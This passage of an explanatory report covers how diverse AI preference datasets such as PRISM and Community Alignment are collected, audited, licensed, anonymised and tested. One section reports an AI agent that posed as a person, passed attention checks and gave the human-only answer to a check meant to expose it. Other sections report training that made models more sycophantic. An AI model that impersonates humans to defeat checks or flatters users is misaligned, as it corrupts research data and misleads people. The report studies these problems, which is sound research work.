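Keeping everyone can also bias the results. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* found that inattentive people were more common among the young and less educated, but that ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of political attitudes. Careless answers can especially distort the data on small groups. Suppose 150 of 3,000 participants answer at random, and 30 of the others belong to a small religious community. If the survey asks everyone whether they belong to it, about 75 of the people answering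 at random will say yes, outnumbering the real members. If it asks people to choose from a list of ten religions, about 15 of them will pick this one and make up about a third of its apparent members.

Meta's audits carry a different risk. Participants had to give their reasons in English, so auditors were partly judging how well they wrote English. Someone in Lucknow may read four Hindi responses carefully and explain the choice as "nice answer, simple", which an auditor could easily mistake for carelessness.

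Removing people after a fixed number of poor reasons magnifies such differences. Suppose auditors check ten reasons from each person, and rate 2% of reasons from fluent writers and 10% from less fluent writers as poor. A rule that removes anyone with at least two poor reasons would then remove 1.6% of the fluent writers and 26% of the less fluent. Checking 20 reasons per person would raise these figures to 6% and 61%, so the rule would also penalise the people who did the most work. A team should therefore limit the share of poor reasons, not the number.

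Auditors should also judge reasons only by whether they fit the chosen response. Letting people write reasons in their own languages would remove one motive for using AI, since those who struggle to write in English are likely to turn to a chatbot.

### AI agents that complete surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that could complete online surveys by itself while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One check had separate instructions for humans (type 17) and AI models (type the first digits of pi), and the agent typed 17 every time. The agent used a model from early 2025. Current models are much more capable, and any of them would easily pass Meta's test with one relevant response.

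AI agents can complete surveys, but that doesn't show how often they do. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* described a study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and another 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online tasks. A detector made by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of the responses from the 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Chatbots outperformed people on nearly all the survey's quality measures, but the flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

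In a separate test, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. Westwood objects that nobody outside the company can test the detector. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so the result may not apply to new accounts. Gordon said he wouldn't confidently predict even the next couple of months.

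*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one questionnaire is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a panel that tracks its members' identities, devices and past behaviour. It also objects that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so others can't reproduce the result. Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. The distinction is still useful, because identity checks may stop an agent from joining a panel but won't stop a real member from asking a chatbot for help.

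Help from chatbots seems to be much more common than fully automated answers. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of their answers were obviously written by AI, but other participants may have used a translator or drafted their answer elsewhere.

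The harm depends on what participants ask the AI to do. Someone who picks a condolence and then has a chatbot correct the English in their reason is still giving their own preference, but if they ask the chatbot which condolence is best, the dataset records the chatbot's preference instead. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, similarly warns that distortions arise when AI shapes how people arrive at an answer and not only how they word it. A blanket ban doesn't distinguish between these uses, so a clearer rule would allow help with translation and spelling but forbid asking AI what to choose.

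### Why diverse datasets are especially vulnerable

Fabricated answers tend to reflect a model's own leanings, so they can remove the variety a team is paying for. Westwood's agent never endorsed two of the statements in a questionnaire about wanting to see society thrown into chaos, whatever person it was playing. Westwood thinks the model's safety training was partly responsible. Changing the instructions fixed this, but a participant who wants quick money has no reason to make the answers more realistic. According to the review of contamination, even modest amounts can shift estimates of public opinion and make extreme attitudes look rarer.

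In a preference dataset, the same model might write the candidate responses, choose between them and explain the choice. Ordinary model responses already lean towards secular and self-expressive values, so the data could then seem to show that people prefer these responses.

A few false accounts distort results most in a small group. If half of a group's 50 real members prefer a traditional response, adding ten fake members who choose it only 10% of the time lowers its measured support from 50% to 43%. Quotas may make this worse, because places for hard-to-recruit groups stay open longest, giving dishonest applicants more time to claim them.

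People can also lie about who they are without using AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and complete surveys for money. Some buy account numbers through Facebook. A team recruiting people with a rare background should check their claims against details the panel recorded earlier, and should not advertise which background qualifies.

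### Signs of trouble in finished data

A researcher can see some problems only by looking at all of a person's answers together. Each of the following signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The slider stays in one place | The responses really were equally good, or the software failed | How the person rated a garbled or irrelevant response |
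| Judgements arrive faster than the text can be read | The person reads fast or had seen the prompt before | Time per word, compared with the person's usual pace |
| The person keeps choosing the same position on the screen | The software didn't shuffle the responses | Whether the pattern continues after shuffling |
| Reasons are nearly identical | The person always likes short answers and says so | Whether each reason fits the response, and whether other accounts use the same sentences |
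| Survey answers contradict the conversations | The person changed their mind or misunderstood a question | A repeated question at a later session |

Someone reading 250 words a minute needs roughly 80 seconds to read the responses in a PRISM opening turn. Ratings submitted within ten seconds are therefore suspicious, but 50 seconds could be enough for a fast reader. Rettig and Blom found that a fixed time limit was unsuitable as the only test because it classed fast readers as inattentive. Speed is also a poor way to detect AI agents, since they can work at a human pace.

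A habit of choosing by position is easier to test for. If the software shuffles four responses, an attentive person who makes 67 choices should pick the first position about 17 times, give or take three or four. Someone who picks it 35 times is almost certainly not choosing by content.

No single sign justifies removing a participant, and someone who uses AI carefully may show no signs at all. A team could invite a random sample of participants to repeat part of the task on a video call, where an interviewer can see that they are working unaided. If their choices differ markedly from those of unsupervised participants in the same group, the team should investigate, although some people may answer differently because someone is watching.

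### Reporting who was removed

Zhang and colleagues report how many people they removed in total but don't break the number down by group. An invented example shows why the breakdown matters. It uses the removal rates from the earlier example of ten audited reasons, with graduates as the fluent writers.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 400 | 200 |
| Removed after attention tests | 8 | 4 |
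| Removed after audits of reasons | 6 | 52 |
| Kept | 386 | 144 |

The audits removed more than a quarter of the non-graduates, whose share of the sample fell from 33% to 27%. The team could miss this if it looked only at the total removed, which was 70 of 600 people, or 12%. The attention tests removed the same proportion of each group, so the team would know to examine the audits first.

A team should publish a table like this for every trait in its quotas and every language, and include people who dropped out before any check. It should also have a second auditor review some of the removals in each group, without seeing the first verdict, to estimate how many were mistakes.

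Where consent and privacy allow, the team should label doubtful answers and release them instead of deleting them, so that other researchers can apply their own rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows how to report results this way. The researchers ran their main analysis on 165 people, then repeated it without those who had given the same answer to all 20 texts, and again without those whom an automated bot check had scored as suspicious, which left 156. One of the main estimates was 0.339 with everyone and 0.343 without the people who always gave the same answer. For a diverse preference dataset, researchers should repeat this test within each group, because removing nine people could greatly change the result for a group of 20 even if the overall average barely changed.

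## Pay, consent and open release

PRISM's participants wrote about abortion, religion and disputes at work in conversations that anyone can now download. Because a team can't recall a public dataset, it has to decide before the first session what to pay participants, what to tell them and what others may do with the data.

### One global rate or local rates

PRISM paid participants £9 an hour everywhere, while Community Alignment paid $28 to $90, depending on country and education. At late-2023 exchange rates, £9 was about $11, so Community Alignment's lowest rate was roughly two and a half times PRISM's.

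A single rate gives people equal pay for equal work, but it is worth far more in some countries than in others. In late 2023, the minimum wage was £10.42 an hour for most British adults and about £1.10 in South Africa. PRISM therefore paid 14% less than the minimum in one country and about eight times the minimum in the other. (This was legal in Britain, because people on a survey panel generally aren't employees.)

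Guidance on crowdwork pay also varies. PRISM paid £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended at the time, when Prolific's minimum was £6. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidelines for the industry, advises developers to pay at least a living wage where each worker lives. By that standard, £9 was generous in South Africa and too low in Britain. Paying the 341 people in the British study the adult minimum wage would have added only about £530 to PRISM's costs. That wage has since risen to £12.71 an hour, so a team that paid PRISM's rate today would fall further below it.

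If pay follows local rates, a developer can pay someone in India less than an American for an equally useful opinion. A reasonable compromise is to set one minimum rate for everyone and raise it wherever the local living wage is higher.

Setting pay by education is harder to defend. A doctor's training makes their check of medical advice more valuable, but a degree doesn't do the same for someone's preference between two condolence messages. Higher rates for graduates may also have added to their overrepresentation in Community Alignment, though the need for English could explain much of it.

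High pay raises a different worry, undue inducement, which is the research ethics term for an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. For a South African on the minimum wage, one PRISM session paid about as much as nine hours of work. Someone in that position might reveal their religion in a public dataset despite misgivings, or lie about their background to qualify. Rather than pay poorer people less, it is better to reduce the risk itself and let people skip sensitive questions without losing money, as PRISM did for its demographic questions.

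The rate probably also affects who signs up. In a rich country, £9 an hour may appeal mostly to people with spare time and few better-paid options, while in a poorer one it may attract professionals. Across PRISM, 47% of participants worked full-time, 13% were students and 7% were retired. Comparing these shares between countries would be a simple first check for this effect.

PRISM paid only for completed stages. Someone who finished the survey but stopped after four of the six conversations would be paid for the survey and get nothing for roughly 40 minutes of chatting. This penalizes people for stopping, especially those who read English slowly or find a conversation upsetting. Paying about £1.40 per conversation would have kept the same hourly rate and removed most of the penalty.

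### What PRISM's participants agreed to

An ethics subcommittee at the University of Oxford approved PRISM. Before starting, participants read a consent form that described the tasks and warned that the models might produce biased, inaccurate or harmful text. The form also explained that the researchers would store each person's data under a number, check the text for personal details, and publish the result in an open repository.

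The consent form had two weaknesses. It listed demographic details and short written survey answers as the information that could identify someone, but didn't mention the conversations, which Kirk and colleagues themselves call highly personal. It also described the purpose as research and mentioned sharing the data with other researchers, but the dataset's terms also allow people to use it to develop AI systems, and the licence on participants' own writing permits commercial use. Someone who agreed to help with research might not expect a company to train a product on their account of a dispute with their boss.

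A clearer consent form would state that companies may train commercial models on the data. It could also ask separately about taking part, publishing the conversations and publishing the full profile, so that participants could agree to the first two and refuse the third.

### What Community Alignment's participants were told

Meta instructed participants to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. Its stated goal was data that "is anonymous and cannot be traced back to any individual". It also told them that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content", which suggests commercial use more clearly than PRISM's form did.

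Zhang and colleagues thank an external advisory group that reviewed the project's plans and commented on its design and implementation. This is useful, but an advisory group lacks an ethics board's usual power to stop a study. In describing the collection, they mention no ethics board, consent form or procedure for withdrawing data. Participants may have accepted terms with the labelling company that covered these points, but outsiders can't check them. Zhang and colleagues later published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers judge finished research, so their review can't replace one done before collection.

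### What withdrawal can achieve

PRISM's participants could withdraw their data within 14 days of submitting it. Kirk and colleagues also accept later requests through an online form and promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying their identity. They plan no other updates to the dataset.

Removing data from the official copy doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. At least one dataset built from PRISM is online with the original participant numbers still attached. The same problem arises with images. LAION publishes links to web images for AI training. In *Questions, answered*, it invites Europeans to request the removal of entries that show them, but it disclaims datasets containing the images themselves, because other people built those from its links. Under European law, an organisation that has to erase data it made public must also take reasonable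 steps to inform others who are using the data, with some exceptions for research. This is difficult if nobody recorded who downloaded it.

Removing a person's ratings from a trained model is harder still, because the model doesn't store them separately. The only sure remedy is to train again without them. This would usually change the model very little, since an average PRISM participant supplied about 49 of the 68,371 ratings, or 0.07%. Personalised systems are partly an exception. The individual model in *PRISM-X* had a separate representation of each participant, which a developer could delete, but the shared part of the model would still reflect that person's ratings.

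A consent form should explain that participants can withdraw their data completely before release but only partially afterwards, because the team can't delete copies that others have downloaded. The team can wait until the withdrawal period ends to publish the dataset, then keep a public list of the ID numbers of participants who withdraw later, so that people with copies can delete those participants' entries.

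### What the licences allow

Both datasets use Creative Commons licences, which are standard permissions under copyright. CC-BY lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source when they share it. CC-BY-NC also bans uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment.

| | PRISM: participants' writing | PRISM: model responses | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC-BY | CC-BY-NC, plus the terms of each model's provider | CC-BY |
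| Can a company train a commercial chatbot on it? | Yes | Not without further permission | Yes |
| Can a company use it in non-commercial research? | Yes | Yes, if the provider's terms allow | Yes |
| Can a company sell a modified copy? | Yes, with credit | No | Yes, with credit |

PRISM's split licence makes the dataset awkward to use for commercial preference training. A company could use the prompts freely, but DPO and reward-model training also require the responses people judged. It could generate new responses to the same prompts, but PRISM's ratings wouldn't apply to them. Kirk and colleagues don't specify which licence covers the ratings, though the ratings are of little use without the responses. The model providers' terms add further limits, since AI companies commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competitor.

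Community Alignment is simpler because one Meta model, Llama 3.3, wrote all the responses. A company should still check that model's licence. If the company uses Llama's output to improve another model and then distributes that model, the model's name must begin with "Llama". The dataset's repository page, *Community Alignment*, also makes users responsible for filtering the prompts participants wrote.

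An open licence makes withdrawal less effective, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for anyone who follows their conditions. But they don't waive participants' privacy rights, so a company with a valid licence may still have duties under data protection law. PRISM's terms separately forbid trying to identify participants, but someone who gets the data from a third party may never see that rule. Requiring people to accept the terms before downloading would help, though it wouldn't bind everyone who later receives a copy.

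### How a profile can identify someone

European data law gives special protection to information about religion, ethnicity, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as the person's explicit consent. The surveys for both datasets asked for some of this information, and the conversations could reveal any of it.

Both datasets identify participants by number, but this doesn't make them anonymous if someone can work out whose number it is. PRISM has exactly one participant from each of 23 countries of birth, including Kuwait. A colleague who was also born in Kuwait, or who knows that this person took part, could find the right row from the country of birth alone and then read the person's religion, marital status and every conversation.

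A stranger would have to identify the participant by elimination. Suppose 10,000 people born in Kuwait live in her country of residence. If a sixth of them are in her age band, half of those are women and 5% of those women share her religion, about 42 people remain. Knowing that she has a postgraduate degree might reduce this to seven, and a remark about a job or a sick parent could then be enough to identify her.

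Large national samples don't remove the risk that participants could be identified. The published shares for Community Alignment imply that it has only two Indigenous participants in Brazil and one person in India who gave their gender as "other". Their records are easy to find in the data. Naming them would take more information, but participants' conversations might contain it, and the most active participants had up to 249 conversations each.

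Kirk and colleagues checked PRISM's text with software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 of the 38,183 texts participants wrote, and a manual check found that all 167 were false alarms. But such software would miss a sentence like "I'm the only vet in my village", which could still identify its writer. Participants may also have described a spouse or an employer who never agreed to appear in a dataset.

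### Detail against anonymity

The details that put a participant at risk also make the data useful, so the main ways to reduce that risk all make the data less useful.

| Option | Effect on the participant born in Kuwait | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regions instead of countries | Joins a group of 50 people born in the Middle East | Researchers can't compare countries |
| Remove people with rare traits | Disappears from the dataset | Losing the 23 people who are alone in their country of birth would remove 1.5% of participants but 31% of the countries |
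| Give full profiles only to approved researchers | Strangers can't download the profile | Approval takes time and staff, and may exclude independent researchers |
| Use a new number for each conversation | Nobody can easily link the conversations | Researchers can't study one person's preferences |

Broader categories protect participants' privacy less than they seem to. Of the 50 participants born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, so region of birth and religion together could still single out one of the other three. A common rule is that every combination of published traits should cover at least five people. PRISM has six age bands, eight levels of education and four kinds of marital status. With two genders, these make 384 combinations, which average about four people each even without country, ethnicity or religion.

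Removing people with rare combinations of traits is the worst option for a deliberately diverse dataset, because they are the people the team worked hardest to include. It would be better to release two versions. The public version would contain broad categories and conversations that a person has checked for identifying details. Researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone could apply for the full profiles and the participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion. The team would need to fund someone to handle applications for years after the project ends.

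### Participation without power

Even with fair pay, full consent and good privacy protection, participants have no control over the systems their answers help to build. They can't make a company use the data or change a deployed chatbot, and they don't share in the profits. One objection is therefore that calling the work "participatory" makes ordinary paid labour sound like a form of democracy.

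Kirk and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They distinguish between participation as work, as an experience and as justice. They claim to have achieved participation as work, saying that people consented and received fair pay and credit. They also report that many participants told them they had enjoyed the task or learned from it. Participation as justice remains an aim, because the researchers can ask for people's views but can't give those people power over companies' models. They argue that a public dataset lets others act on those views, and that its impact depends on AI companies, researchers and policymakers.

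The claim about credit is weaker than the claim about pay. Participants must stay unnamed for their own protection, so anyone following the CC-BY licence credits the researchers. *The Uli Dataset* could make nearly all its participants co-authors because they were willing to be named.

An open licence gives participants no share of the profits companies make from their data. A team could instead release the whole dataset for non-commercial use only, sell licences to companies, and pay the proceeds to participants or their communities. But some companies would use other data, and participants would then have even less influence on the chatbots people use than under an open licence.

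In its Community Forums, Meta gives participants educational material, small-group discussions and access to experts before they "weigh in" on difficult questions about technology. Participants can reach a more informed view than people rating responses on their own, but Meta still decides what to do with it.

A dataset team can at least share the power it has. It could give a panel of elected participants a vote on who may see the full profiles and whether to allow new uses of the data. It could also ask companies that train on the dataset to report what they changed as a result, and pass these reports on to participants through the panel.

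## Testing what the finished data can support

A developer might use a finished preference dataset to learn which model people like best, to adapt a chatbot to each user, or to choose a response that a divided group can accept. A dataset can work well for one of these and be nearly useless for another, so each use needs its own test.

### Turning PRISM's ratings into a ranking

Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by converting ratings into comparisons between pairs of models, then scoring the models with a random walk. For example, ratings of 80, 60, 58 and 20 produce six comparisons, one of which counts as a tie because 60 and 58 are so close.

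Suppose the walk covers three models, A, B and C. At each step, it picks one of the other two models at random and moves there with a probability equal to that model's win rate against the current one. If A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time, the walk spends about 48% of its time at A, 32% at B and 21% at C, and these shares are the models' scores. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the walk visits strong models more often.

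The ranking of these 2023 models depended on the subject and on who was judging. Anthropic's Claude 2 did well in unguided conversations but not in controversial ones, while zephyr-7b showed the opposite pattern. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than it did overall.

The differences between conversation types are more reliable than those between groups of participants, because there are about 2,200 conversations of each type. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, which leaves about eight comparisons between each pair of models, and even random groups of 100 people gave unstable rankings. The researchers also picked out each model's largest rise and fall in rank across the groups, and some of these would be large by chance.

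OpenAI's GPT models did worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both datasets, so the method can't explain the difference. They looked for possible reasons by reading contests between GPT-4 and a model called Command, then tested their ideas on every response. Longer responses, numbered lists and a closing question raised ratings, while line breaks lowered them. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also lowered ratings, and outright refusals lowered them more.

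Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. Individual ratings also vary because people disagree, ask different questions and use the slider differently. Refusals could therefore explain little of that variation and still account for much of a small average gap between two models.

### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

Prolific has since run a much larger test, called HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who all work for Prolific, ranked 28 models using judgments from 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities.

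The researchers recruited participants for 22 groups, each defined by country and one other trait: age, ethnicity or politics. Their statistical model estimates each chatbot's overall strength, then adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. This helps show whether young Democrats like a chatbot because they are young or because they are Democrats. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census.

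Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

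Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so chance should affect the three traits to a similar degree, and the larger figure for age is probably real. But a small difference in popularity can move a model several places when its rivals are close, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked about different things as well as liking different answers.

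Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations don't consistently bring out these qualities. A team comparing models on safety therefore needs prompts that test it.

HUMAINE's participants answered five questions about each comparison, so its 119,890 judgements amount to only about one comparison per person. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to study how groups differ, but they can learn almost nothing from it about any one person's tastes.

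### When one ranking shuts people out

Separate rankings help only the groups that a team has thought to separate. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single ranking can fail a large minority that nobody has identified. Suppose 60% of people rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The usual method, which scores models by how often they beat each other, puts A, B and C on top, so the top three are the models that the 40% like least.

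In a different population with exactly the same win rates, each person's favourite could be A, B or C. A team can't distinguish the two populations from win rates alone, however many comparisons it collects. It also has to know which comparisons came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability. A list of the top k models passes if no more than 1/k of people prefer any single outside model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is 33%. The list A, B, C fails because 40% of people prefer F to all three. The list A, B, F passes because it includes everyone's favourite.

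The researchers' algorithm repeatedly looks for people whom the models chosen so far serve badly, then adds models for them. For choosing a single list, their proof allows a group about 16 times larger than the limit, so it guarantees nothing for a top ten. The algorithm did much better than that in tests based on data from LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, while the standard ranking could break the rule. PRISM would suit a similar test because it records who made each judgement, although the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models.

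### Predicting one person's choices

A personalised reward model should predict someone's choices better than a model that ignores who is asking. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested this on PRISM. Their method learns a small set of scoring functions from everyone's choices, then combines them differently for each person:

person's score = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + …

One function might give higher scores to detailed responses and another to warm ones, though training doesn't label the functions. For a new person, the method keeps the same functions and learns only how much weight to give each, so it can work with little data.

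The researchers used 1,286 participants who had held at least six conversations. They learned the functions from half of these people and treated the other half as new. Participants supplied an average of about four examples each. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | People used to learn the functions | New people |
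|---|---|---|
| No training on PRISM | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Trained on PRISM, same scores for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL (personalised) | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL (personalised) | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe (personalised) | 71.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe was 8.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the model that used the same scores for everyone. VPL and PAL, two earlier methods, did worse than that model on new people, so personalising can make results worse when data are scarce.

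LoRe's gain is surprisingly large for four examples per person, especially as Chen and colleagues found that estimates of a participant's tastes from two halves of their PRISM conversations were almost unrelated. But LoRe's accuracy rose as new people supplied more examples, which suggests that it learned something about them. A good check would be to give each new person someone else's weights. If accuracy barely fell, most of the gain would have come from better shared functions.

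More recent gains are smaller. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports beating the best earlier personalised method on PRISM and Chatbot Arena data by an average of 2.77% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) shows how little data PRISM has per person. It tests another personalised method on 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each. Its other dataset, of Reddit post summaries, has about 3,750 labelled pairs from each of 40 people. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per person, which makes it a useful intermediate case, but none of these three studies used it.

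Average accuracy can also hide poor results for small groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained models on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, then measured how much more probable each model made the response a participant chose than the one they rejected. In both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for under-represented education groups. These groups supplied few of the comparisons, so the overall average obscured the problem.

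Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number, β, to represent how strongly people's choices depend on the difference between two responses. Imai and colleagues instead let β vary and learned its distribution, so that weak or ambiguous preferences had less influence. On PRISM, this improved the average that counts every group equally, without reducing the ordinary average. But they tested on only 425 examples per dataset. About 3% of PRISM's participants hadn't finished secondary school, so a sample that size would contain roughly 13 examples from them.

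### Asking the same people again

Predicting old choices is easier to test than whether people will like a new model's responses. Kirk and colleagues tested the latter in *PRISM-X*, with these results for its four models:

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Average rating compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
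| Trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on PRISM clearly helped, even on emotional wellbeing, which wasn't one of PRISM's conversation types. Adapting the model to each individual added only about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the two trained models wasn't statistically significant.

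Some of the benefit came from the trained models writing longer responses. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a first response by 57%. Adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage over the original, but the individual model's advantage remained significant.

Training also made the models more sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter) by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more like a friend seeking a relationship by 0.6 points. Participants rewarded them for this, but Kirk and colleagues warn that both traits may harm people in the long run. A higher rating after one conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model serves people well.

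The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile. When it read the person's actual conversations, its overall scores for the four models closely matched the human ones. But it identified the person's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings on the favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for a rough ranking of models, but not for testing personalisation.

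### Whether participants reward agreement

Preference data could teach a model to flatter people if participants usually choose whichever response agrees with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three datasets for this pattern, using an AI grader to score how far each response supported or challenged the user's claims.

In HH, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's gap is smaller partly because the two responses were equally agreeable in most of its pairs. But when ties are excluded from all three datasets, people still chose the more agreeable response less often in Community Alignment (52% of the time) than in HH or Chatbot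 Arena (59% in each).

The contrast was larger when users made invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants leaned slightly against it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative participants and more varied responses may help capture preferences against inappropriate agreement. Their comparison can't isolate either cause, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. Three of the researchers also worked on Community Alignment.

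### Combining preferences on shared prompts

Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge each shared prompt, partly so that others could study how to combine conflicting preferences. No published study appears to have used these prompts yet to compare voting rules or predict how opinions divide.

For voting rules, the data have a serious limitation. Suppose ten people rank four condolences:

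| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |
| 1 | D | B | C | A |

A has the most first choices, so it wins under plurality voting, even though six of the ten people rank it last. B wins under the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. B also wins under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice.

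Community Alignment would record only the first choices, so a researcher could work out that A wins under plurality but not that B wins under the other rules. PRISM's ratings usually give a fuller order, but only one person rates the responses to each prompt. OpenAI's collective alignment study is better for comparing voting rules because it collected full rankings from several people on each prompt.

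*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method in which a jury of personal reward models ranks candidate responses and then votes. Freedman found that changing the jury or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Freedman favours instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't split its support, and language models often produce near-copies. The jurors represented simulated people with moral views assigned to the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't show what real groups would choose.

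Community Alignment is better suited to testing whether a model can predict how opinion is split, such as 60% for one response and 40% for the others. But if half the population would choose a response, the share in a group of ten will differ from that figure by about 12 percentage points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear wrong by that much. Researchers can still compare two prediction methods by averaging over thousands of prompts, as long as they report this unavoidable error.

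*CommunityBench* (2026) tests a related skill, predicting what different Reddit communities prefer, and finds that current systems have only a limited ability to infer a community's norms. It uses votes on posts in place of direct judgements.

### Use in released models

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues name a publicly released chatbot trained on their dataset. They published their papers alongside the data, too early to report later uses, and a company could train on either dataset without announcing it. But the studies described here trained research models, so they are not evidence that PRISM or Community Alignment has changed the chatbots people use every day.

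### Judging a new dataset's claims of diversity

Each question in this checklist comes from a problem in the collections or in studies that used them.

| Question to ask | The problem behind it |
|---|---|
| How many participants live in each country? | PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but none lived in 40 of them |
| How large is the smallest group the team describes? | PRISM has only 31 Muslim participants |
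| How many people made most of the comparisons? | In HH, 28 people gave more than 80% of the feedback |
| Which traits did the team leave unmatched? | Community Alignment's balanced US subset has over twice as many left-leaning people as right-leaning |
| Whom did the quality checks remove? | Meta removed at least 350 people but published no breakdown by group |
| Which subjects did the team exclude? | Community Alignment's prepared prompts avoid politics, health and civil rights |
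| Did different groups judge the same material? | In PRISM and HUMAINE, people chose their own topics, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in subject |
| Do the candidate responses differ in ways that matter to people? | With ordinary sampling, only 15% of sets of four contained a response with traditional values |
| Does the form of judgement suit the planned use? | Community Alignment records only first choices, which most voting rules can't work with |
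| Did each person give enough answers for personalisation? | Six conversations per person in PRISM give very noisy estimates of individual tastes |
| Does the team report results for each group? | Imai and colleagues found that averages hid weaker results for small education groups |
| Did real people judge the trained model? | In *PRISM-X*, simulated users often misidentified a person's favourite |
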